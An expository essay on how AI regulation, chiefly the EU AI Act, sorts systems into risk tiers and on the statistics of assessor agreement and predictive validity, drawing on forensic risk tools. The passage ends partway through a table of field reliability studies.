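# Reliability and Validity of Risk Tiering Schemes for AI Systems

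## How AI rules sort systems into risk tiers

Many AI rules sort systems into risk tiers, which determine the duties or safeguards that apply to each system. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other software largely alone. The Canadian government uses tiers for its own automated decisions, and companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide how to protect a new model.

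Under the EU's AI Act, software that plans shop workers' shifts may be low-risk if it uses only neutral inputs, such as predicted customer flow, but may well be high-risk if it uses characteristics of the employees. This example comes from *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe that classified 628 German AI startups. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, gives a more detailed case. A retail scheduler uses punctuality, no-shows, declined shifts and customer ratings to rank the workers for each slot, and gives the most important shifts to those ranked highest. The Commission counts it as high-risk because lower-ranked workers may get fewer shifts and less pay.

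Many real products fall between the clear cases. A system is in the high tier if it allocates tasks based on "individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics", according to the Act's Recital 57, as reprinted by the German data-protection firm DATUREX. The inputs need not concern conduct, since the European Commission also puts in the high tier a system that assigns civil servants to posts by test scores, preferences, vacancies and seniority. Two careful people could disagree about whether a rota program that uses only contract hours and the days each person can work belongs there too.

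Agreement is whether different assessors would put the same system in the same tier. An assessor is whoever assigns the tier, which could be the provider that built the system, the deployer that uses it, a regulator, an outside reviewer or a language model. Prediction is whether systems in higher tiers cause more harm. A scheme that does well on one may still do badly on the other. For example, every assessor in Europe might agree that the ratings-based scheduler is high-risk and the customer-flow scheduler is not, even if both did equal damage to the people who work the shifts.

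### The steps of the EU AI Act

The first step in sorting a system under the Act is to check whether the Act covers it. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act imposes no duties on software outside this definition, whatever its effect on people. A rota spreadsheet with formulas written by a manager would probably fall outside it, even if the formulas penalised lateness as heavily as a machine-learned ranking would. The definition also covers many harmless programs. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola explains in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, a 2025 article on the Act's structure, that the Act needs tiers because imposing the same duties on every AI system would be disproportionate to the risk most of them pose.

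The next rules are the bans in Article 5. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, now lists nine. They include bans on social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Some bans require judgement, for instance about whether a manipulative system is harmful enough to count. Some have exceptions. For example, an employer may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

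The Act does not specify which tier such an excepted system belongs in. Gil Gasiola would place it directly in the high-risk tier, because the exception rests on a trade-off and the danger remains. He treats other exceptions differently. For example, the ban on crime prediction covers systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits, so a system built on other evidence was never banned, and its assessor continues to the next step. His reading is sensible, but another assessor could defend a different one.

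A system that Article 5 does not prohibit can be high-risk by either of two routes, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains with examples. Article 6(1), the route for products, applies when two conditions are both met. First, the AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices. Second, that law must require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by someone other than the manufacturer.

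The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of "safety component". According to its preamble, the old definition was too unclear for providers to tell whether their systems qualified. Legislators thus acknowledged that it made consistent classification difficult. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The new definition excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or quality control where safety is not at issue. Another new paragraph brings back any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so an assessor of software that tunes an infusion pump for efficiency still has to judge what would happen if it failed.

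Article 6(2) is the route for uses. Annex III names eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system in one of these areas stays out of the high tier unless it matches a use listed for that area, as the European Commission stresses in its draft guidance on the annex. Small differences in purpose can therefore change a system's tier. The list includes software that rates the creditworthiness of private individuals but not software that only examines company accounts. The appliedAI Institute for Europe gives the example of predictive maintenance, which may be lower-risk on factory machines and high-risk on wind turbines, even when the technique is the same.

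Adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's tier, because the system's purpose is unchanged and so its use stays on the high-risk list. Splitting a hiring system into innocuous modules does not lower the tier either, because the European Commission treats parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. It applies the same principle to chains of AI agents. However, Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed use as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk.

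Article 50 adds transparency duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as such. Systems that meet none of these descriptions have no mandatory requirements tied to their tier, though a few general rules, such as the one on staff training in AI, still apply.

Under the EU AI Act, a system's risk tier depends almost entirely on its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider, which bears the costs of a high tier, makes the initial assessment under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. The European Commission tries to limit the provider's discretion in its draft guidelines. Under these, a general-purpose system marketed for every use is high-risk if the provider excludes high-risk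 uses only in its terms of service. A customer who puts a low-tier system to a high-risk use can also legally become its provider. The guidelines are still a draft and are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

Even specialists sometimes lack the facts to classify a system. The appliedAI Institute for Europe assessed public descriptions of 2,451 uses with a language model, followed by legal review and manual checks, but could not classify 69 of the 628 startups. One of them sells motion tracking to sports organisations and clinics, and its public description leaves unclear whether the system can also identify the people it tracks. A provider would know the answer, so this number overstates how often insiders would have this problem. It better reflects the difficulty for an outside reviewer who has only a website to work from.

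The institute classified 142 of the 559 remaining startups (25.4%) as high-risk. In 2021, the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. Part of the gap comes from the institute's method. It labelled each startup by its riskiest use, when the average startup had about four uses, and it did not account for the Article 6(3) exemption. Counting each use separately and applying the exemption would very likely give a lower share.

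### Why a system can fall under two headings

The European Commission still draws the EU AI Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk: unacceptable at the top, then high, limited and minimal. The limited level covers systems with transparency duties. A system can belong to both the high and limited levels, although the pyramid suggests that each system has only one. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers is high-risk as a recruitment tool, and its provider must also tell applicants that they are talking to a machine. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had to create a separate group for high-risk startups that also had transparency duties.

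The two high-risk routes can also overlap. A medical device that reads emotions from a patient's face could be both an Annex I product and an Annex III use. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the provider in such cases now follows the conformity assessment that the product law prescribes.

Gil Gasiola rejects the pyramid for similar reasons. He argues that each system should belong to exactly one risk level and that each level should have its own set of rules. The transparency duties in Article 50 meet neither requirement, so he treats them as a parallel regime. They apply to any system that meets their conditions, including high-risk systems, and each duty applies separately. For example, the only transparency duty for a chatbot that produces no synthetic media is to disclose that it is a chatbot. Gasiola also argues that the pyramid omits a level. A provider that uses the Article 6(3)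 exemption must still document its assessment and register the system, which is more than the rules require for a minimal-risk system and less than they require for a high-risk one. His own scheme also has four levels: unacceptable, high, "non-high" and minimal. The Omnibus shortened the registration form for exempted systems but kept the duty to register, so his reason for adding the "non-high" level still applies.

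The pyramid is defensible as a teaching aid, and Gil Gasiola grants that visual tools help people understand a difficult law. Most of the legal literature has adopted it. But whether a study uses the pyramid can affect how much agreement it finds between assessors. Two assessors may agree on every duty that the interviewing chatbot carries and still record different tiers, because one of them treats transparency as a tier and assigns the chatbot to it. A study therefore has to fix its categories before it counts disagreements.

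A provider can use evidence about its own system to take a listed use out of the high tier, but there is no matching procedure for moving an unlisted system into that tier if it turns out to be dangerous in practice. Gil Gasiola also objects to this gap, which he calls a significant loophole. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add whole categories of use to it, but that process is slow and does not address individual dangerous systems. The rules will therefore leave some harmful systems in the bottom tier, however well the assessors do their work.

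### When the rules apply

The rules for the high-risk tier do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them through the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The dates below are from the Official Journal.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight bans |
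| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

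The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms that the delay for marking does not extend to the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots and deepfakes. The postponed part of the Act includes the Article 6 classification rules, so providers have not yet had to sort their systems under them. As of December 2026, there is therefore no body of official high-risk classifications to check for agreement or compare with harm.

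Old systems will complicate any later check. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Two rota programs with the same functions could therefore belong to the same tier but carry different duties because one went on sale a month earlier.

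The European Union moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's Annex I where the Act's own duties mostly do not apply. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, so systems labeled "high-risk" will need somewhat different paperwork in different industries.

### Three ways to build a tier

The EU's scheme lists uses that legislators have decided in advance are dangerous. An assessor then decides whether a system's purpose matches an entry on the list, so disagreements are about what the entry means or about the facts of the product.

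Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire. Officials who plan to automate an administrative decision answer fixed questions about the project, and the score places the project at one of four impact levels. Assessors can disagree on individual answers, and one answer can change the level if the score is near a cut-off.

Developers of the most advanced models use capability thresholds to sort them into tiers. They test a model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, and apply stronger safeguards once it reaches a threshold. The tier depends on what the model can do, regardless of how buyers intend to use it, so disagreements are about test results and how much evidence is enough to assign a tier.

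### The terms used for agreement and prediction

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different assessors reach the same result when they judge the same case independently. If five lawyers discuss a rota program and then all call it high-risk, their agreement doesn't show that they read the rule the same way, because they may have persuaded each other.

Predictive validity is how well a tier or score assigned in advance matches the harm that follows. One input is the base rate, the share of all cases in which the harm occurs in a given period. If 1,000 shift-scheduling programs are used for a year and 20 of them cause workers to lose pay they were owed, the base rate is 2%.

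Discrimination is how well the scheme ranks those 20 programs above the other 980. (This statistical term has nothing to do with unfair treatment.) Calibration is how closely the expected rate of harm in a tier matches the observed rate. Suppose the scheme puts 500 programs in its high tier, including all 20 harmful ones, and its designers expected one high-tier program in ten to cause harm. The ranking worked, since no harmful program was placed in the low tier. But only one high-tier program in 25 caused harm, so the scheme is poorly calibrated and overstates the tier's risk. The AI Act gives no expected rate of harm for any tier. Researchers could one day test how well it ranks systems, but to test its calibration they would first have to supply the expected rates themselves.

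An override is a decision to replace the tier that the rules or the tool produce with a higher or lower one. For example, an official makes an upward override by ordering third-level safeguards for a system that the questionnaire places at the second level.

Most of the evidence on how well such tiers perform comes from forensic risk tools, which courts, prisons, parole boards and secure hospitals use to judge how likely a person is to offend again when deciding on sentences, supervision or release. An assessor, often a psychologist or probation officer, uses files and interviews to rate fixed items such as age and earlier convictions. The total, or in some tools the assessor's guided judgement, puts the person in a category such as low, moderate or high risk. Researchers have studied these tools for decades because the results affect a person's liberty and other people's safety, and because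 the tools are well suited to testing. Two assessors can rate the same file independently, and court records show years later who was convicted again. The comparison with AI is limited because each forensic case is one person, while a single rota program may run in hundreds of shops and change with every update.

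## What agreement and prediction statistics can show about a tier

### Correcting agreement for chance

Suppose two assessors each sort the same 100 AI systems into a high tier and a low tier. Each places 10 systems in the high tier, but only 5 of these are the same. Both place the same 85 systems in the low tier, so they agree on 90 of the 100 systems, a raw agreement of 90%.

Luck alone would have produced most of this. If both assessors had picked their 10 systems at random, the chance that both flagged a given system would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that neither did would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum of the two, 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the assessors actually filled:

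kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use these figures to compare agreement measures. They give two other cases with 90% raw agreement. In one, each assessor flags 5 systems with no overlap, so kappa is −0.05. In the other, one assessor flags 20 systems and the second flags those 20 plus 10 more, and kappa is 0.74. Assessors can therefore reach 90% raw agreement with almost any level of skill at picking out the high tier.

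Kappa also falls when a tier is rare, even if the assessors are just as accurate. Suppose two assessors each classify 95% of the systems in every tier correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on about 90% of systems however many are high-risk. But kappa is 0.81 if half the systems are high-risk, 0.45 if one in twenty is, and 0.14 if one in a hundred is.

Many statisticians regard this as a defect in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* repeats the complaint that kappa treats assessors as if they were always guessing, and so gives them no credit for recognising that most cases really are of the common kind. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which is steadier when one category dominates. It gives 0.88 for the pair of assessors whose kappa is 0.44.

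This steadiness also has a drawback for risk tiers. The B-statistic is about 0.90 even for the two assessors who never flagged the same system, and they would serve a regulator badly if it relied on them to find high-risk systems. The fall in kappa also partly reflects a real problem. When one system in a hundred is high-risk, about 84% of the systems flagged by each of the careful assessors above belong in the low tier. A simple remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement separately for each tier. In the first example, agreement is 50% on the high tier (the 5 shared systems, counted once for each assessor, out of 20 high ratings) and 94% on the low tier.

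Kappa in its basic form handles two assessors and treats every disagreement alike. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of assessors, gaps in the data and ordered tiers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

To get the observed disagreement, a researcher pairs each rating of a system with every other rating of the same system, scores each pair by how far apart the two tiers are, and averages the scores. The expected disagreement is the average score over pairs drawn from the whole pool of ratings, regardless of system. A missing rating removes some pairs. For the two assessors above, observed disagreement is 10% and expected disagreement about 18%, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Rare tiers lower alpha for the same reason. When nearly all ratings fall in one tier, the expected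 disagreement is small, so a few disagreements are enough to make the observed disagreement almost as large.

A researcher measuring agreement has to choose how much each mismatch between tiers counts. The simplest rule counts all mismatches equally, while an ordinal rule counts a mismatch between neighbouring tiers less than one between distant tiers. In an example by Krippendorff, four observers sort twelve items into five categories, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Krippendorff's alpha is 0.743 under the simple rule and 0.815 under the ordinal rule, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. The higher figure is fair if a one-step error does little damage. Under the EU AI Act, however, one step can separate a short disclosure notice from a full set of high-risk duties, so a study that reports only the ordinal figure could overstate the scheme's reliability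 for providers.

### The base rate and false alarms

In the next example, 20 of 1,000 systems cause serious harm within a year, so the base rate is 2%. Before the year began, a scheme had put 250 of the systems in its high tier, including 15 of the 20 harmful ones.

| | Caused serious harm | Did not | Total | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 15 | 235 | 250 | 6% |
| Low tier | 5 | 745 | 750 | 0.67% |
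| All systems | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The positive predictive value, the share of high-tier systems that go on to cause serious harm, is 6%, so the other 94% are false alarms. The tier is still informative, because a high-tier system is nine times as likely to cause serious harm as a low-tier one. The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful system ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Here it is 0.76, which is respectable but does not show how many false alarms there are.

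Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, made this problem central to the study of psychological tests. They argued that a test is efficient only if it produces more correct decisions than using the base rate alone, and complained that test developers virtually never reported base rates. The scheme in the table fails by that standard, because it is right 760 times out of 1,000, while calling every system harmless would be right 980 times.

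But counting correct decisions, as Meehl and Rosen did, treats both kinds of error as equally bad. That makes little sense when a false alarm means unnecessary paperwork and a miss means an injured patient. If safeguards always work and cost the same for every system, imposing them on the high tier is worthwhile when one serious harm is worse than the cost of about 17 sets of safeguards (1 / 0.06). Extending them to the low tier is worthwhile only when it is worse than the cost of 150. Between those two values, the scheme is right to require safeguards only for the high tier, despite its false alarms.

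People often confuse the share of harmful systems that a scheme places in its high tier (here 75%) with the share of high-tier systems that are harmful (6%). Meehl and Rosen saw colleagues make the same mistake with diagnostic signs, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, report that Harvard medical staff and students answered 56% on average to a question of this kind, when the correct answer was 2%. If a regulator truthfully announced that the high tier contained three-quarters of the harmful systems, many listeners would wrongly conclude that most high-tier systems were harmful.

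The gap widens as harm becomes rarer. If only 2 systems in 1,000 caused serious harm and the scheme separated them from the rest as well as before, the positive predictive value would drop from 6% to about 0.6%. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the more extreme example of a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the test never gives a false alarm, everyone who tests positive has the condition. One false alarm per 13,000 healthy people cuts that share to 4.9%. Missed cases matter much less. If the test also missed a tenth of the true cases, the share would only fall to 4.5%. A tier for very rare catastrophes will therefore consist mostly of systems that would never have caused one, unless its criteria produce almost no false alarms.

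### How unreliable assignment limits prediction

A scheme can't predict harm well if assessors assign its tiers haphazardly. The attenuation formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, gives the size of the loss:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the tier × reliability of the harm record)

The true correlation is what researchers would find if every system were in its correct tier and every harm were recorded. Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same thing, such as the tiers that two assessors assign to the same systems. The square root is needed because both assessors' errors lower the correlation between their tiers, while only one assessor's errors lower the correlation between that assessor's tiers and the harm.

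When two assessors flag equally many systems, as in the first example, the correlation between their ratings equals kappa. A kappa of 0.44 therefore reduces the measured correlation between ratings and harm to about two-thirds (√0.44) of its true value, even if the harm record is perfect.

If assessors with that level of agreement sorted the 1,000 systems, they would put about a quarter of the systems that belong in the high tier into the low tier, and the same number of low-tier systems into the high tier. The high tier would then contain about 12 of the 20 harmful systems instead of 15. The rate of harm would be 4.7% in the high tier and 1.1% in the low tier, so a high-tier system would be only about four times as likely to cause harm as a low-tier one, compared with nine times if the criteria were applied correctly. A researcher who saw only the harm records might blame the criteria for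 this smaller difference, when the cause was how people applied them.

The formula assumes that assessors' mistakes are unrelated to each other and to the harm. Both assumptions could fail for AI systems. If providers are most tempted to understate the tier of their most dangerous products, mistakes will be concentrated among those products, and the tiers will predict harm less well than the formula implies. Assessors who share a misreading of the rules, perhaps because they attended the same training, will agree on the wrong tier.

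### What tiers lose

Even when raters agree perfectly, cutting a score into tiers loses information, because two projects in the same tier may have very different scores. If scores follow a bell curve and harm rises linearly with them, being in a high tier made up of the top quarter correlates with harm about 73% as strongly as the full score does.

The damage can be worse when a tier combines two scales. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid that turns ratings for probability and severity into a priority such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size and can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

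Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof. Cox measures risk as probability times severity and sets three modest conditions. Every hazard rated high must be a greater risk than every hazard rated low. A small increase in probability and severity must never move a hazard straight from low to high. Hazards of equal risk should get the same rating, at least when that rating is high or low. For a three-by-three grid with three ratings, only one layout meets all three conditions. It rates a hazard low if either its probability or its severity is in the bottom third, high if both are in the top third, and medium otherwise.

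That layout still ranks some hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with probability 0.30 and severity 0.95 has a risk of 0.285, but the matrix rates it low because its probability is in the bottom third. A hazard with probability 0.35 and severity 0.35 has a risk of only 0.12, but the matrix rates it medium. These errors occur because hazards of equal risk lie along a curve while the cells have straight edges, so some cells always contain a mixture of higher and lower risks. In a portfolio of only the two kinds of hazard above, the matrix would wrongly order every pair containing one of each, and ranking at random would do better. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which arise when more probable hazards tend to be less severe. That pattern is plausible for AI, where small errors are common and disasters are rare.

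*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes 24 problems with risk matrices and proposes replacing them with fully quantitative methods. This is good advice where the necessary data exist. For most uses of AI they don't, and an invented probability of 0.03 isn't obviously better than the word "low". A law also needs a cut-off to determine whether a duty applies. Regulators who use a scored questionnaire can at least keep the full scores, so that researchers can later check whether the cut-offs were sensible.

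### When the harm has never happened

Twenty serious harms in 1,000 systems would be plenty for a study. But many of the harms that most worry legislators and AI developers are much rarer, and some have never occurred, so a record with no harm is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

If each case has a probability p of causing the harm, the probability of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting zero complications with new keyhole techniques in samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above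 about 3%.

Now suppose that none of the 1,000 systems causes any harm. The upper bound is 1.2% for the 250 in the high tier and 0.4% for the 750 in the low tier. The high tier looks riskier only because it is smaller. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar problem in drug regulation, where guidance uses the 3/n rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make them look more common than they are. To show with 95% confidence that a harm affects fewer than one system in 10,000 a year, a researcher would have to follow 30,000 systems for a year and see no cases.

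For software, even that may overstate the evidence. The rule requires independent cases, and 300 shops that run the same rota program share its flaws. If the program has a bug that appears only when the clocks change, 300 months without a reported failure across 300 shops amount to little more than one observation. The count also depends on whether anyone was looking for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the investigators searched for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long.

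*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) objects to using upper bounds to be on the safe side, because they can backfire in later calculations. It argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and proposes that analysts start from an explicit estimate based on what else they know, then update it with the data. For example, a hospital adopting a new diagnostic program could start from the record of similar programs. A really new capability may have no similar record, and the answer will then depend mostly on whose starting estimate the analyst adopts. The estimate is still useful because others can see and dispute it, but it can't validate a tier.

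### When safeguards hide the risk

A further difficulty, the treatment problem, is that tiers are supposed to change outcomes. Suppose the 250 high-tier systems receive safeguards that prevent 12 of their 15 serious harms. The harm rate falls from 6% to 1.2%, which is less than twice the rate in the low tier. If the safeguards prevent 14, the rate falls to 0.4%, below that of the low tier. A researcher with only the harm records would then conclude that the scheme ranks systems backwards, although it identified the right systems and the safeguards worked. If the safeguards were useless, the rate would stay at 6% and the tier would look highly valid.

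Safeguards can also distort the records in the other direction. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, so a harm from a high-tier system will be more likely to be recorded than the same harm from a low-tier system.

A tier should therefore predict the harm that would occur without its safeguards. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) interpret the first stage of the Act's classification as an estimate of the risk that a system would pose without any regulatory intervention. Nobody can observe that risk directly once the Act's duties apply, but some study designs can approximate it.

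The most straightforward design is to assign tiers without acting on them. Researchers could classify a sample of systems now, seal the results and record the harm that follows. For the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the high-risk duties don't begin until 2 December 2027, which leaves about a year for such a study. Some providers will already be preparing to comply, which could affect the harm recorded, and a year may be too short to observe rare harms.

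The Act's exemption for systems already on the market gives researchers more time to study systems that are not under the high-risk duties. They could compare old systems that would be high-risk with old systems that would not. They could also compare old high-risk systems with new ones to estimate what the duties achieve, but this comparison is weaker because newer systems differ in other ways and some providers may hurry products to market to beat the deadline.

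Where a score decides the tier, as in the Canadian questionnaire, researchers can compare projects just above a cut-off with projects just below it. These groups should be nearly alike except for their safeguards, so the difference in harm measures how much the safeguards prevent. Adding the prevented harm to the observed harm gives an estimate of the harm the tier was predicting. For example, if 3 harms are observed and 12 are prevented, the estimate is 15. The method fails if officials adjust answers to stay under the cut-off, which an unusual cluster of scores just below it could indicate. The estimate also applies only to projects near the cut-off, and the safeguards' effect may be different for the riskiest projects.

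Disagreement between assessors can be useful. If a regulator assigns applications to its staff at random and some staff are stricter than others, chance will put similar borderline systems in different tiers, which comes close to an experiment. This would rarely work under the AI Act, because providers make the first assessment of their own systems. A real experiment would be better. A regulator that can't inspect every high-tier system in the first year could choose at random which to inspect first, and in the meantime compare harm from the inspected systems with harm from those still waiting.

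### Whether prediction is the right test

All of this assumes that a tier is a kind of forecast. Legal scholars disagree about that.

Martin Ebers, a legal scholar, argues that a law described as risk-based needs empirical support for its categories, and that the AI Act largely lacks it. The Act lists criteria for adding new high-risk uses, but no official document explains how legislators applied those criteria to the original list. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations while admitting that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the Council then proposed further entries with little or no justification. Ebers concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. In his view, they cover some harmless tools, such as software that finds duplicates in datasets, and omit some healthcare software that endangers patients but doesn't legally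 count as a medical device. He wants the Commission to revise the list using evidence, and to weigh a system's benefits separately from its risks.

The Act's wording gives Ebers a strong starting point. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and a claim about probability is a claim about how often something happens. His conclusion that the tiers are arbitrary is harder to accept, because legislators can have good reasons to regulate a use before anyone has counted the damage. They may know, for instance, how similar decisions went wrong when people made them. Waiting for recorded harm would also let a dangerous system run until enough people had suffered. The demand for evidence is more convincing for revisions of the list than for its first draft, and Ebers says that risk regulation must be able to correct its categories later.

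The opposing view is that tiers express legal judgements about severity and rights. No one may violate a right, even rarely, and scholars such as Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave doubt that violations fit on a scale from trivial to serious. Ebers shares part of this worry and thinks a risk-based law is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights, partly because it works with averages and can count a severe injury to one person as only a small harm to society.

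This view fits the bans in Article 5 best. When police scan every face in a public square in real time, the system interferes with privacy whenever it is on, so there is little left to predict. The view fits hiring software less well, since an employer's ranking tool may or may not reject qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, and some tools will do so more often than others. The Article 6(3) exemption for systems that pose no significant risk also rests on a prediction that can turn out to be false. If no record of harm could ever count against a tier, it would be hard to explain why the law allows that exemption. Agreement between assessors matters on either view, because providers with identical systems have a claim to the same treatment even if the tier predicts nothing.

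Gasiola and colleagues try to combine the two positions in a two-step framework. An assessor first weighs the system's potential harm to health, safety and rights against its legitimate purpose to determine the risk it would pose without regulation. The assessor then weighs how much regulation would reduce this risk against the burden it would place on providers, deployers and regulators. Depending on the result, the law avoids the risk with a ban, reduces it with mandatory requirements or accepts it.

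The paper then considers how to combine probability and severity. Expected risk is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its severity, so a catastrophic harm with a tiny probability can count as a minimal risk. The paper argues that the Act first selects uses whose potential harm is severe and considers probability only afterwards, for instance when a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption. A regulator who started with probability would select a different set of high-risk systems, because they would exclude rare but severe harms before considering severity.

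This reading explains features of the Act that expected risk alone can't, such as the ban on most real-time face recognition by police. It also suggests a fairer test of prediction. Researchers should compare systems whose potential harms are similarly severe, such as hiring tools that did and did not use the exemption, and see whether the exempted ones cause less harm. Comparing raw counts of harms across the whole Act would ignore severity, since a low-tier shopping assistant may cause thousands of trivial harms and a high-tier system only a few grave ones. Even a well-designed scheme might not rank systems perfectly by harm. If tiers also reflect benefits and burdens, two equally harmful systems can rightly belong in different tiers because one has a better purpose.

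The framework's weak point is how it measures severity, which needs a number because the balancing includes expected risk. The paper acknowledges that money is a poor measure of harm to free expression or democracy, although an EU court once awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully sent abroad. It suggests ranking severities instead. A ranking can show that one harm is worse than another, but not by how much, so an assessor can't multiply it by a probability or weigh it against a provider's costs without further assumptions. Cox's objections to matrices also apply here. The framework clarifies which judgements an assessor has to make, but two careful assessors could easily make them differently.

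The probability of harm also depends on what counts as a case. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an AI system may be very unlikely to cause harm in any single interaction but very likely to cause some harm over a year. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a chatbot that had a million conversations a year would cause about ten harms in that time. Its provider could truthfully report a probability of 0.001% by counting each conversation as a case, or nearly 100% by counting each year as one.

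The authors call it "risk hacking" when a provider chooses whichever method produces the lower tier. In one of their examples, a provider treats a harm it has never observed as having a probability of zero, which gives it a reason to collect as little data as possible. The authors recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. The 3/n bound would be a useful one to include because it gives providers a reason to collect more data. A provider with 300 independent trouble-free cases could claim only that the probability of harm is below about 1%, while one with 30,000 could claim that it is below 0.01%.

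## Field studies of agreement between assessors using forensic risk tools

Most of the evidence on whether forensic assessors agree in real cases comes from studies of two tools. One is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which measures psychopathic traits that courts often treat as a sign of how dangerous someone is. An assessor scores 20 items as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present), and the usual cut-off for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. Some items describe personality, such as lack of remorse, and others describe conduct, such as juvenile delinquency.

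The Static-99R estimates the risk that a man who has committed a sexual offence will commit another. Assessors score its ten items from records, according to *Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores*. The items include the man's age at release, his earlier sex offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Many field studies used the Static-99, an older and almost identical version.

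Researchers usually report agreement on scores as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed. The rest comes from differences between assessors and from chance errors. The ICCs below are for a single assessor's score unless otherwise stated.

### Research settings and real cases

In research studies, assessors agree closely when scoring the PCL-R and the Static-99R. The PCL-R manual gives an ICC of 0.87 for total scores. *Psychopathic traits and offender characteristics*, a study of young Finnish homicide offenders, reports 0.90 for 20 files that all its raters scored after training. Reviews of the Static-99R give figures between 0.84 and 0.95.

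Agreement on the PCL-R is usually lower in real cases. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) pooled 15 field studies in which independent evaluators had scored the same people, and found an average ICC of 0.70. The average was 0.83 in Canada, 0.67 in Europe and 0.65 in the United States. The paper defends the PCL-R against critics, and one of its authors, Robert Hare, created the tool and earns royalties from it. The results of the individual studies are more useful than the average because they vary so widely. The table gives some of these PCL-R results, along with two Static-99 results that the paper cites for comparison.

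| Tool | Setting | People scored twice | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Canada, sex offenders referred for treatment | 178 | 0.90 |
| PCL-R | Sweden, forensic psychiatric patients | 43 | 0.89 |
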